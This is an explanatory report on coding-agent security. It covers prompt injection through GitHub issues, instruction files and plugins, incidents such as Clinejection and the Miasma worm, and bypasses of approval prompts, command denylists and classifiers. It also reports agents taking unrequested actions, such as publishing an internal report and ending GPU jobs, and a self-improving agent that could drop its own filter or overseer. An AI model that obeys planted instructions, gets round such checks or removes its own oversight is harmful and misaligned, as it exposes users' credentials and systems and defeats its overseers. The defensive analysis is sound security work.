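The danger of persistence is that even rare mistakes can accumulate. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an agent has a 1% chance of taking in a defect in each cycle of self-improvement, and that nothing ever removes one. The chance that it has a defect after 100 cycles is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

or about 63%. An ordinary agent that starts afresh each time has the same 1% risk in every session, but a defect from one session doesn't affect the next.

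Now suppose that a defective agent has a chance r of losing its defect in each cycle. Over a long period, agents must become defective as often as they recover. If s is the share of cycles the agent spends with a defect, then 0.01 × (1 − s) = r × s, which gives

s = 0.01 / (0.01 + r).

If r is also 1%, the agent is defective half of the time. This share falls to 10% if r is 9%, and to 5% if r is 19%. Even a fairly weak check helps a lot if it runs in every cycle and has a real chance of finding the defect.

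Real defects don't arrive and disappear at constant rates, and nobody has measured these rates for an agent in everyday use. But the experiments give some idea of what affects the removal rate, r. When the agent continued on clean tasks, r stayed close to zero for the certificate flaw, while tasks aimed at that flaw raised it considerably. Selecting agents by score can also hinder removal, because an agent that learned a bad habit by being scored on a benchmark will score worse on that benchmark without it.

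## What happens when agents run unattended in build pipelines?

Many projects run a coding agent in their build pipeline to sort new bug reports, review pull requests or repair failing tests. GitHub's pipeline system, GitHub Actions, runs workflows, which are files kept in a project's repository. Each workflow lists the events that start it, such as a new issue, and the steps to run. When one of those events happens, GitHub starts a temporary machine, called a runner, that carries out the steps unattended.

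An injected command can do more damage in a build pipeline than almost anywhere else. On a laptop, a stranger's text does nothing until a developer has the agent read it, but in a pipeline the stranger can start the agent by opening an issue. Nobody is asked to approve the agent's commands, because the job has to run without waiting for a person. The runner also holds credentials. GitHub gives each job a token for the repository, the project adds an API key for the model, and a release job has the tokens used to publish the software. An attacker doesn't need a server to collect these credentials, since an agent that can comment on an issue can post them publicly.

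Running agents unattended in build pipelines is common. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GitHub search in September 2026 found about 30,300 workflow files that mention Claude Code's workflow component, 2,200 that mention Codex's and 1,600 that mention Gemini CLI's. Not all of these workflows accept text from strangers. *Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls a workflow hijackable if an outsider's text reaches the prompt, credentials are available while the job runs, and the agent has tools that can disclose them. It found 4,174 such workflows among 112,568 from active repositories, or 3.7%. The sample seems to include many workflows without an agent, so the share among workflows with one is probably higher. The researchers ran their attacks on private copies with fake secrets, so the figure counts exposed workflows rather than actual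 thefts.

### Comment and Control

The name "Comment and Control" comes from an earlier disclosure by the security engineer Aonan Guan, who worked with researchers at Johns Hopkins University. It is a pun on "command and control", the channel attackers use to direct malware, because this attack uses GitHub comments as the channel. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces Guan's post of 15 April 2026, which covers agents from three vendors.

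Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic workflow that checks pull requests for security flaws, copied each pull request's title into the prompt. It did not limit the agent's tools, and the agent's process inherited all the job's environment variables. In Guan's test, a crafted title led the agent to run commands and publish an API key and the repository token as a "security finding". Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10, paid Guan $100 and blocked the one program he had used. The company also said the workflow "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection".

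Gemini CLI's workflow posted its own API key in a public comment after reading a crafted issue and its comments. Google paid $1,337. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Google's fix added warnings to the model's instructions but left the agent's tools unchanged. Guan similarly criticized Anthropic's fix because the agent still had far more tools than a review needs. He had not attempted a full bypass of that fix, so his criticism is based only on its design.

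Guan's attack worked on GitHub's Copilot agent even though the agent started only when somebody assigned it an issue and had three safeguards. Guan hid instructions in a part of an issue that GitHub doesn't display, so a maintainer would see only an innocent task to assign. A filter removed secrets from the environment of the agent's commands, but not from that of its parent process. A scanner checked the agent's commits for tokens, but recognised them only in their usual format. A firewall limited network access, but allowed traffic to GitHub, where the attacker could collect the result. GitHub called the exposure a known "architectural limitation" and paid $500.

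Requiring a person to start the job therefore helps less than it seems to. Fendley and colleagues describe another gap, in which the attacker changes the text after a maintainer has read it but before the agent reads it. A manual trigger works only if the agent receives exactly the text the maintainer saw. Guan recommends listing the few tools and secrets a job needs and withholding everything else. None of the three vendors did this in their immediate responses.

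### Black Hat 2026

In August 2026, researchers from the security firm Novee presented attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex at the Black Hat USA conference. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that they found the flaws in the vendors' own repositories, in default configurations, and that a single malicious issue could be enough for an attack. Other organisations with similar defaults may have been exposed in the same way.

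With Claude Code, instructions in an issue led to remote code execution, and the researchers could read arbitrary files and steal GitHub and Anthropic credentials. Anthropic released several patches during disclosure before it assigned the flaw CVE-2026-54316.

Gemini CLI restricted shell commands and isolated the agent's environment, but the researchers got around both protections. The attack could have led to tampered releases, and Google gave it the highest possible severity score, 10.0. In CVE-2026-12537, commands ran before the sandbox started. Even a strict sandbox can't contain such commands, so isolation has to be in place before the harness loads anything from the repository. Google changed how Gemini CLI decides what to trust when it runs without a user. The change could break existing workflows, but it addresses the cause more directly than the warnings Google had added after Guan's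 report.

The Codex finding concerned AGENTS.md, Codex's project instruction file. If one stage of a workflow could write to that file, an attacker's text could stay there and direct the agent in later stages. This is a small version of the persistence that makes self-improving agents risky. OpenAI separated the stages in its own repository and documented the file as an untrusted input. Other organisations with similar workflows have to separate the stages themselves.

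### Instructions that arrive with the code

A stranger may be able to give an agent instructions by adding a new instruction file to a pull request, without changing an existing one. To review the pull request, the runner downloads the proposed version of the project, and the agent loads any instruction file it finds there. Isbarov and colleagues tested this on real GitHub runners, in temporary repositories that they deleted after each run.

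How the text reached the agent often mattered more than its content. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each resisted all four attacks in issues and pull request descriptions but neither of the two that used an instruction file. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted every attack in this comparison, so the choice of model matters too. But the researchers ran each attack only five times, and an attack that failed all five times could still have a true success rate of up to 43%.

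Some of the attacks didn't involve a command. In one, a pull request contained a subtle flaw in security code, and its instruction file contained instructions to leave such code to a separate security team. Claude didn't report the flaw, though it had done so when the file was absent. If an agent reviewed changes to its own harness in this way, a stranger could get a harmful change into the agent's next version without stealing anything.

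Isbarov and colleagues then measured how well several workflow settings work, using nine attacks and five ordinary reviews.

| Setting | Attacks that still worked, of 9 | Ordinary reviews that still worked, of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 9 | 5 |
| Don't save the repository token on disk | 6 | 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 | 4 |
| Remove instruction files before the agent starts | 3 | 4 |
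| These three together | 2 | 4 |
| Run the agent only for trusted authors | 0 | 4 |
| All four together | 0 | 3 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 9 | 4 |

The first of these settings is the easiest to recommend because it takes one line to change and had no downside in the tests. It stops the standard step that downloads a project's code from also saving the job's token in git's local settings, where a later command could read it. It doesn't protect other keys or stop anyone from misleading a reviewer.

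Running the agent only for trusted authors stopped all nine attacks, but this was almost guaranteed because they all came from outside contributors. The setting also denies automatic reviews to those contributors, who may be the reason a project uses them. The author filter alone would not stop a harmful instruction file that somebody had already merged, so there is still a reason to combine it with the other three settings, even though the table shows no benefit from doing so. Removing the agent's permission to merge prevented automatic merging, but the agent still gave the wrong reviews, which a maintainer might act on.

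Even without shell access, a restricted agent can cause a command to run. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) describes workflows in which a later step inserts the agent's answer into a script. This can allow ordinary command injection through that answer, and the usual fixes apply.

Developers could easily miss these problems if they tested their agents only in simulation. Of 14 attack routes that worked on real runners, the AgentDojo simulator predicted four, and two other simulators predicted none. Isbarov and colleagues point out that these simulators were not designed for build pipelines, and the simulated runners lack the leftover credentials that the attacks depended on.

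### Clinejection

Researchers ran all of these tests, but someone had already carried out a similar real attack on the open-source agent Cline. On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow in which Claude Code responded to new issues. Adnan Khan explains in *Clinejection* (2026) that anyone with a GitHub account could start the workflow, that the agent could run shell commands, and that the workflow copied the issue's title into the prompt.

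The maintainers had restricted the issue job's repository token, and the job held no publishing credentials. But workflows on a project's main branch share a cache, a store of downloaded files that saves build time. Someone who controlled the issue job could replace files in the cache, which the nightly release job would later load while it held Cline's publishing tokens. Those tokens could also publish the normal version, because the marketplaces tie them to a publisher or package, not to nightly builds.

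Khan reproduced the injection in a copy of the repository and reported the flaw on 1 January 2026. After trying several times to reach the company, he published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow that day, stopped its release jobs from using the cache, and began replacing its credentials. On 11 February it told Khan that it had revoked all the old ones, but it had deleted the wrong npm token. On 17 February, someone used the still-valid token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program, altered to also install OpenClaw, a different AI agent.

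The altered version was online for about eight hours, according to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, which cites Cline's security advisory. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs rated the impact as low because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the package didn't start its background service, The Hacker News (2026) reports. The statements Cline sent to Khan include no count of affected machines, though the number in the title of grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* is often repeated. Khan had warned that malware could reach millions of developers through Cline's editor extension, but Cline's audit found no unauthorised release of it between 21 December and 9 February.

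The thief probably used the issue workflow, though this is not proven. Khan found signs of a tampered cache in failed release jobs from 31 January to 3 February, before he published anything. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an investigation of the incident, concludes that the attacker had found Khan's public test and used it against Cline. If so, the theft came before the disclosure. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after the disclosure, but that date fits the tampered release better than the theft of the token.

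Removing the trigger immediately stopped attacks through new issues, but it could not recover a stolen token. Cline also required a maintainer to approve production releases, which didn't help because anyone with an npm token can publish outside the pipeline. Plate recommends trusted publishing, in which the registry accepts releases from a designated pipeline, and disabling publication with ordinary tokens. These measures would have made the stolen npm token useless, though they wouldn't stop an attacker who can run code inside the release job.

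Clinejection comes close to the danger of an agent helping to build its own successor, since text that one coding agent read apparently led to a tampered release of another. The attacker did little with the opportunity, only adding an installation step and leaving Cline's main program file identical to the previous version.

### The Miasma worm

The criminals behind the Miasma worm attacked both package publishing and coding agents. Tenable traces the campaign to a stolen developer credential, not to prompt injection of an agent. The credential had been in logs from password-stealing malware for seven weeks before anyone used it. On 1 June 2026, the worm compromised 32 of Red Hat's npm packages and began collecting more credentials.

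The package counts largely agree. StepSecurity (2026) lists the 32 Red Hat packages and, on 3 June, four versions of a package from the company Vapi. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) counts 57 packages in more than 286 versions for the wave of 3 June. The sum of 32 and 57 is 89, which is consistent with Tenable's total of "89-plus".

The repository counts can't be added together because they measure different things. GitHub disabled 73 repositories in four Microsoft organisations, according to Tenable. StepSecurity counted 236 repositories that stored stolen credentials under a single account, so its figure isn't a number of victims. SafeDep documents harmful changes to five source repositories, mantine-datatable and four related ones.

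In those five repositories, the attacker presented the change as a routine update but planted a program that would start through Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor, the editor VS Code or the project's own test command. The worm used the files that tools run when a developer opens or tests a project, so the attack didn't depend on manipulating a model. SafeDep dates these changes to 3 June, while Tenable dates the wave against coding assistants to 5 June.

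Miasma also exposed a limit of trusted publishing. Some of the malicious packages carried valid provenance attestations, signed records of how and where a package was built. These records can show that a package came from the expected pipeline but not that its code is harmless, so they give little protection once an attacker controls what the pipeline builds.

Dataminr (2026) reports that on 9 June somebody published what they claimed was the worm's complete toolkit, with code aimed at 15 AI coding agents. ThaiCERT's *Miasma Malware Campaign Found Hiding Malicious Code*, citing Microsoft, describes one of the attacks that followed, in which criminals used one maintainer's account on 24 June to publish more than 20 malicious package versions in under three seconds. This version of the worm could read secrets from a runner's memory, so removing them from environment variables would not have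 been enough to protect them.

Replacing the credential the attacker had at any time during the seven weeks would probably have prevented the first wave. Restricting who can start a workflow would not have, because the credential was valid. Opening an unfamiliar repository in isolation, before any agent or editor has loaded its settings, is a useful precaution against the planted files. Disabling a repository, as GitHub did, stops it from spreading the worm but also makes it unavailable to its users.

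### Plugins that update themselves

Code from outsiders can also run unattended on a developer's machine, through plugins that add skills, commands and tools to a coding agent. Red Hat (2026) warns that every component of a Claude Code plugin runs outside a sandbox with the user's full permissions. If a plugin follows the latest version in its repository, one malicious commit reaches everyone who installs it afterwards.

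Pinning is supposed to prevent this. A marketplace reviews one version of a plugin and records its hash, a 40-character code that git calculates from the contents and history. Any change to the code produces a different hash, so users should receive only the reviewed version until the marketplace approves another.

In September 2026, the security firm AIR disclosed a flaw called Plugin4Shell that defeated this protection. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* reports that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned version but never checked that they had received it. Git allows a branch, a named line of development whose contents can change, to have a name that looks like a hash. In Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore substitute other code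 while the pin still appeared correct. Gemini CLI had a different fault with the same result.

Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so when a marketplace moved a plugin's pin to a newer version, the substituted code could reach people who had already installed the plugin, without any action on their part. The attack depends on where the plugin's repository is hosted, because GitHub rejects branch names that look like full hashes, while Bitbucket and self-hosted git servers allow them.

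AIR found the flaw in May, built working attacks on all four agents and told the vendors in June. Anthropic fixed it in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot when Help Net Security published its report. Google retired Gemini CLI without patching it, so existing installations remain vulnerable, and advised users to move to its newer agent, Antigravity. The agent itself has to compare the code it received with the pinned hash before running any of it, so a marketplace can't solve the problem by reviewing plugins more carefully.

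The Plugin4Shell attacks were AIR's own demonstrations. AIR reports that a plugin it built for earlier research spread to more than 26,000 agents. It also reports finding 925 actively used skills that had been hijacked from their original maintainers and reached 134,000 agents. Judging by these figures, an attacker could realistically start by controlling a trusted plugin. But AIR sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, so it benefits if the danger looks large, and it overlooks Clinejection when it calls Plugin4Shell the "first supply chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem".

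## Do approval prompts, command filters and the model's own judgement hold?

Most coding agents check the model's tool call before running the command. The harness may ask the user for approval, compare the command with a list, or have a language model decide. These checks stop many mistakes, but researchers have bypassed all three, usually with ordinary shell or filesystem features.

### Why people approve almost everything

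An approval prompt requires the user to accept or reject an action before the agent takes it. A developer may see dozens of prompts a day, nearly all for harmless commands, and soon starts to accept them by habit, which is known as approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of the prompts in Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

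Most commands are safe, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic's controlled study is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with habituation.

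The testers had nothing of their own at risk, so developers may be more careful on their own machines. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it used the study to justify replacing prompts with automatic approval. But even people who caught three times as many dangerous commands as these testers would miss more than half of them.

Many users turn off some or all approval prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permission checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

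Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for individual actions. Some of those plans are surely rejected over programming style rather than security. Still, the gap suggests that users would answer more carefully if a harness requested approval less often and for larger pieces of work.

### When the prompt names the wrong file

Even a careful user can approve a harmful action if the prompt describes it wrongly. The earlier attack with a forged maintainer's comment worked partly this way, because the agent's explanation repeated the forgery. Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published in July 2026, describes a simpler version using symbolic links.

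A symbolic link is a file that points to another path, which may be anywhere on the computer. A program that opens the link normally opens the file at that path. Git can store symbolic links, so a cloned repository can contain one. In Wiz's tests, a link looked like an ordinary project settings file but led to a sensitive file outside the project, such as the one that controls who may log in remotely. The repository included instructions to change the "settings", and the agent altered the sensitive file when it followed them.

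Wiz found versions of this flaw in six coding assistants.

| Assistant | What the user saw | Vendor's response by 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | An undo button, after the change | Fixed in language server 1.69.0 |
| Google Antigravity | A prompt with the link's name | Fixed on 22 May 2026 |
| Cursor | A proposed edit with the link's name | Fixed in 3.0 |
| Claude Code | A prompt with the link's name | Rejected the report; later versions show a warning |
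| Augment | No question at all | Acknowledged the report, no fix announced |
| Windsurf | Accept and reject buttons, after the change | Acknowledged the report, no fix announced |

In Claude Code's case, the model correctly identified the real target in its reasoning, but the approval prompt showed only the harmless name. Better judgement by the model would not have helped this user, because the screen never showed the real target.

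Anthropic replied that the attack was outside its threat model, the dangers a product is meant to withstand, because the user had confirmed that they trusted the folder and then approved the edit. Wiz argues that consent requires accurate information. Wiz has the better argument, since trusting a folder doesn't mean agreeing to changes outside it, and a developer can't weigh a risk that the prompt hides.

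Anthropic later told Wiz that it had shipped a warning about links in version 2.1.32, nine days before Wiz's report arrived. But Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as the one it reported on, so the warning may not have covered this case. Wiz confirms that versions from 2.1.173 find the link's real target and warn the user. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports no evidence that anyone has used the flaw in a real attack.

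The fix takes little work. The harness should follow the link before it writes the prompt, show the real path, warn clearly if that path is outside the project, and change nothing until the user has answered.

### Why a command filter has to predict the shell

A filter checks each command against a list and needs no human attention. A denylist contains commands the agent may never run, and an allowlist contains those it may run without asking. Many agents use both and ask the user about any other command.

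A shell doesn't run a line exactly as written. It first removes quotation marks, replaces variables with their values and runs any commands nested inside the line. A filter that reads the original text has to predict both what the shell will turn it into and what each program will do, and a typical Linux system has hundreds of programs with overlapping abilities.

Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, measured how often denylists fail for the second reason alone. They collected 1,709 denylists, with 13,332 rules in total, from GitHub projects that use Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode. Their tool, ShellSieve, searches each list for permitted commands that have the same effect as a forbidden one. It covers seven effects on files: reading, writing, creating, deleting, copying, changing permissions and changing ownership.

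ShellSieve uses a language model to identify, from each program's documentation, which of these effects the program can have. It then runs the model's proposed command in a sandbox on specially marked files and checks whether the effect occurred, so effects the model invented can't enter the results. If the effect didn't occur, the model gets the error message and up to five chances to correct the command.

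For each effect, Chen and Lin calculated

fragile share = lists that block some of the commands with that effect but miss others / lists that block at least one.

The result ranged from 69.0% to 98.6%, depending on the effect. One list, for example, blocked six familiar programs from displaying files that hold secrets but did not block many other standard programs that can display them.

The true shares may be higher, because the model probably missed some commands and the study left out network access. But the standard for "fragile" is demanding. Chen and Lin inferred each list author's aim from what the list blocked, and an author who blocks the usual deletion command may only want to prevent accidents. The figures show that these lists can't stop an attacker, though some weren't written for that purpose.

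Completing the lists isn't realistic either. To block every way of reading a file on the test system, an author would have to add 217 commands on average, many of which programmers need for other work. The typical program with several abilities got past 664 lists, compared with 281 for a program with one. Most of the missed abilities appeared in short summaries of common uses. The whole ShellSieve evaluation took three hours and $25 of model use, so an attacker could search one project's published list quickly and for very little money.

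Chen and Lin also found a gap in the list of programs that can run arbitrary code, which Anthropic maintains for Claude Code so that a user's own allowlist can't allow them automatically. The list left out a standard text-processing program that can start a shell. Anthropic had already written of this mechanism that "any list will inevitably be incomplete".

### GuardFall and the Cursor flaw

Adversa AI's *GuardFall* focuses on how the shell rewrites text. In June 2026, the security firm reported weaknesses in ten of eleven popular open-source agents. Hermes Agent, opencode and Goose compared the raw text of a command with forbidden patterns, and their filters missed almost everything that the shell would later rewrite. Opencode's filter let through all 16 test cases, and Goose's let through 22 of 23. Two other agents split the command into words much as a shell does, which caught more but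 still missed some nested commands and harmful options. The other five had no such filter or relied on a container, an isolated environment that users can turn off.

An attack also required the model to produce the harmful command and the agent to run it without asking for approval. In Adversa AI's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused direct requests for harmful commands but often produced the same commands when they looked like routine build work. Agents in build pipelines normally run commands without asking, so the second requirement is often met.

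The eleventh agent, Continue, has the best filter in the survey. It asks the user for permission when it can't tell whether a command is safe, such as when the command contains a variable or sends text to another interpreter. None of the 21 commands designed to evade the filter ran without permission. But this protection depends on somebody reading the prompts, and Continue's command-line version has an automatic mode that skips them. In that mode, 18 of 24 harmful commands ran or would have run.

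An allowlist avoids having to name every dangerous command, but it can fail even when every program on it is harmless. The CVE Program's *Cursor has a Terminal Tool Allowlist Bypass via Environment Variables* (2026) describes such a case, CVE-2026-22708. Before version 2.3, Cursor's automatic mode let some shell built-ins run even if they weren't on the user's allowlist. Built-ins are commands that the shell carries out itself, and some change environment variables, which many programs read as settings. An attacker who misled the agent could change those settings before a permitted program started. The program's command would look the same to the filter and the user but do something different.

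Cursor now asks for approval of any command its parser can't classify. According to Lisichkin's *The Agent Security Paradox* (2026), the flaw was reported in August 2025 and fixed in January 2026. Lisichkin also quotes Cursor's warning that its allowlist is "best-effort" and not a security guarantee.

The CVE Program rates the vulnerability's severity at 7.2, while CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-22708* lists it as 9.8. The two scores use different versions of the CVSS scale, and the CVE Program also rates the attack as harder to carry out.

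### Filters compared with typed tool handlers

A typed tool handler is ordinary code in the harness that does one job and accepts only certain types of value. One example is the safer design for CAI's search tool, which has a separate field for each part of a search. The model never writes a command line, so the handler doesn't have to predict how a shell would interpret one.

| | Denylist | Allowlist | Typed handler |
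|---|---|---|---|
| The model supplies | A whole command | A whole command | Values for a few fields |
| Something nobody foresaw | Runs, unless another check stops it | Needs approval, if the filter recognises it | Has no field, so the model can't request it |
| Typical failure | Another program has the same effect | A permitted program has a harmful option or altered settings | The handler has a bug, or its job includes running project code |
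| Main cost | The list is never complete | Frequent questions | Somebody has to write and maintain each handler |

Typed handlers are the stronger design because a missing case makes the agent less useful rather than less safe. Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most prompts with automatic decisions, relies on this difference. It lets the dedicated tools for reading and searching files run without further checks but sends shell commands to a language model for judgement.

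A typed handler can also check a request against fixed rules. Rashidi cites the Open Agent Passport, a system that compares each tool call with a written policy before the call runs. Under a strict policy, the attackers' success rate fell from 74.6% to zero. That result assumes the attacker hasn't compromised the checking program. Rashidi also points out that such defences assume the policy's author is honest and rarely account for mistakes in the policy.

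Typed handlers have limits too. The file-editing tools in GhostApproval already took a path and new contents as separate values, but the harness didn't check where the path actually led. Argument injection can defeat a handler that carelessly passes a value to another program. A handler that runs the project's tests will run whatever code the tests contain. Coding agents also get so many unusual tasks that most developers will want to keep a shell, so handlers reduce the number of commands that need judging, but some will remain.

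### Letting a model decide

Since August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's plans. In this mode, a second language model acts as a classifier and allows or blocks actions that need judgement. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the text the agent has read, so a stranger can't address it directly through a comment. Another check scans that text for planted instructions and warns the agent about them. Edits inside the project skip the classifier because the user can review them later, but those files may contain commands that another program will run.

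The classifier first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking. If that decision is to block, it checks the action again with more detailed reasoning. In Anthropic's tests, the second check reduced wrongly blocked actions from 8.5% to 0.4% of ordinary traffic. However, it also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate after both checks could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

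It still blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the inattentive testers blocked only 13.6% of the same commands. These commands were clearly dangerous, though, and an attacker would choose less obvious ones. Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every command carefully, and recommends that people personally review important changes to live systems.

Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models with the permission checks off, so the result is much stronger evidence for the models' training than for the classifier. The Codex results are better evidence that a reviewing model helps, because 19.03% of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded with full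 access and 5.83% with Codex's automatic reviewer. Comparing the two companies is less fair, because Anthropic chose the test and OpenAI released a new reviewer soon afterwards.

### Friendly Fire

In July 2026, the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, published an attack called Friendly Fire that got past both Claude Code and Codex. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf altered a copy of an open-source Python library and asked the agents to test its security. They used Claude Code in auto mode with three Claude models, and Codex with GPT-5.5 and its automatic reviewer.

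The library's documentation recommended a script as the project's own security check, but the script started a harmful program. The agents read the documentation, treated the script as part of the task and ran it without asking the user. Milanov and Khlaaf designed the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it worked unchanged on the other models.

In some runs, the model noticed that something was wrong but ran the program anyway. Claude Sonnet 5 found that the added files weren't part of the original library, and Claude Opus 4.8 found that the program didn't match its supposed source code. Noticing a warning sign is therefore not enough without a rule that it must stop the action.

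The attack was hard for automatic approval to catch because the command appeared to match the request. Someone who asks for security testing may well want the agent to run a security script. The harm was in files that came with the project, and Claude Code's classifier doesn't receive the output when an agent inspects such files. Withholding that output protects the classifier from manipulation but also removes evidence it could use.

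Milanov and Khlaaf write that they repeated the attack "numerous times, with success" but give no success rate. Trajectory Labs' test, in which no attack succeeded, used different scenarios, so the two results are compatible. Together they show that a perfect score on one set of attacks is a poor predictor of the score on another.

The AI Now Institute concludes that no agent able to run arbitrary code should read untrusted data, and that better models can't remove the weakness. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI accepts the weakness but thinks the conclusion is too broad. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, he blames setups in which one process reads untrusted text, runs commands and has access to sensitive systems, with only a classifier as protection. His version is more useful in practice because a team can separate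 those powers and still use an agent, whereas the institute's advice, followed literally, would rule out coding agents for most open-source work.

### What the checks are still good for

Much of the harm these checks prevent involves no attacker. At Anthropic, auto mode stopped Claude from publishing an internal report on a public site after an upload had failed. In another session, it blocked commands that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Rashidi cites a measurement in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions in up to 17.1% of cases. Even an incomplete denylist can help, because an agent that makes a mistake will often use the most familiar command.

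The checks also make an attack more expensive. With auto mode on, planted text has to escape the scan, mislead the agent and lead to a command that the classifier accepts. If two checks fail independently, the chance that both miss an attack is the product of their separate chances. In Anthropic's study the testers missed 86.4% of the dangerous commands and the classifier missed 11.0%, which would give

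0.864 × 0.110 ≈ 0.095,

or about 100 of the 1,053 commands. The testers actually refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so 110 would have passed both. The two checks seem to share some blind spots, and adding an inattentive person to a good classifier gains very little.

Each refusal can also leave a record. An agent that suddenly requests a forbidden command may have read planted text, and the log can help an investigator find where it came from. Claude Code returns control to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, which limits how long a misled agent can keep trying.

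Approval prompts are less useful for a self-improving agent, because nobody can answer them through weeks of benchmark tasks. If the agent may edit its whole harness, a later version can also weaken a command filter or leave out the call to a classifier, as SICA could in principle do with its overseer. This can happen without an attacker, because a filter that blocks useful commands can lower the benchmark score, and a version without it may then be selected. Developers can prevent this by keeping the checks in a separate program and having the operating system stop the agent from changing it.

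## How much damage does a sandbox prevent?

Prompts, filters and classifiers try to stop a harmful command before it starts. With a sandbox the command may run, but it can reach only some of the machine's files, programs and network connections. The expected damage from an attack is roughly

expected damage = p × L,

where p is the chance that a harmful command runs and L is the average loss when one does. The earlier checks lower p, and a sandbox lowers L.

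Adding a sandbox can also raise p, because many users stop approving commands one by one once they have it. In Anthropic's study of approval prompts, testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, so without prompts about 100 would have run for every 86 that ran with them. A sandbox that cuts the average loss by more than 13.6% more than offsets this increase. For a user who catches half of the dangerous commands, the sandbox would have to cut the average loss by more than half.

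The operating system is a better place to enforce these limits than the harness, as NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains. A harness can inspect a tool call before it runs, but it can't see or control what the program does afterward. That is how permitted search and git commands started other programs. The operating system applies a sandbox's limits to every process inside it, however the process started.

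### Rules, containers and small virtual machines

The kernel is the core of the operating system. Programs need it to open files, start other programs or use the network, so developers can enforce limits there.

The lightest kind of sandbox is a set of kernel rules for a program that otherwise runs normally on the host. macOS has Seatbelt for this. On Linux, Landlock limits which folders a program can use, and seccomp limits which kinds of request it can make to the kernel. These rules add little overhead, but they can be coarse. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) points out that Landlock can't give a program access to a folder while blocking particular files inside it.

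A container gives a program its own files, process list and network connection. The program can access only the host folders shared with it. But it still uses the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can let the program escape.

A microVM has its own small kernel, and a program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, simulates its hardware. An attacker who takes over the inner kernel still has to break out of the monitor. Amazon's cloud service uses microVMs to run its customers' code, according to *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026). OpenAI's *Sandbox security* also recommends running agent-written code on isolated machines, such as virtual machines. Prasakis considers containers weaker than microVMs but doesn't rank Seatbelt against either, because the ranking depends on which attacks a defender is defending against.

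Suppose planted text leads an agent to run a script that looks for passwords, changes files and sends what it finds to a stranger's server. The table shows how much of this the script can do. The sandbox rules are Claude Code's, with the sandbox turned on. The container and the microVM share only the project folder with the host and have unrestricted network access.

| | No sandbox | Operating-system rules | Container | microVM |
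|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home folder | Can read and change it | Can read most of it but not change it | Can't reach it | Can't reach it |
| Workspace | Can read and change it | Can read it and change most of it | Can read and change it | Can read and change it |
| Network | Any address | Approved addresses only | Any address | Any address |
| Other processes | Can stop the user's other programs | Depends on the rules | Can't see the host's | Can't see the host's |
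| Kernel | The host's | The host's | The host's | Its own |

A separate kernel doesn't stop the script from sending the project's source code to the stranger, because that depends on the network settings. The script can change the workspace in every column, because the agent has to be able to change it to do its job.

### NVIDIA's three mandatory controls

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests AI systems by attacking them, considers three controls mandatory. One is blocking network connections except to known, trusted destinations. Without a connection, a script can't send out stolen files, and an attacker can't control the machine remotely. NVIDIA also recommends restricting DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, because a script can hide data in the names it looks up.

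Another control blocks writes outside the workspace. Without it, a sandboxed script could add commands to the shell's start-up file, and they would run outside the sandbox the next time the developer opened a terminal.

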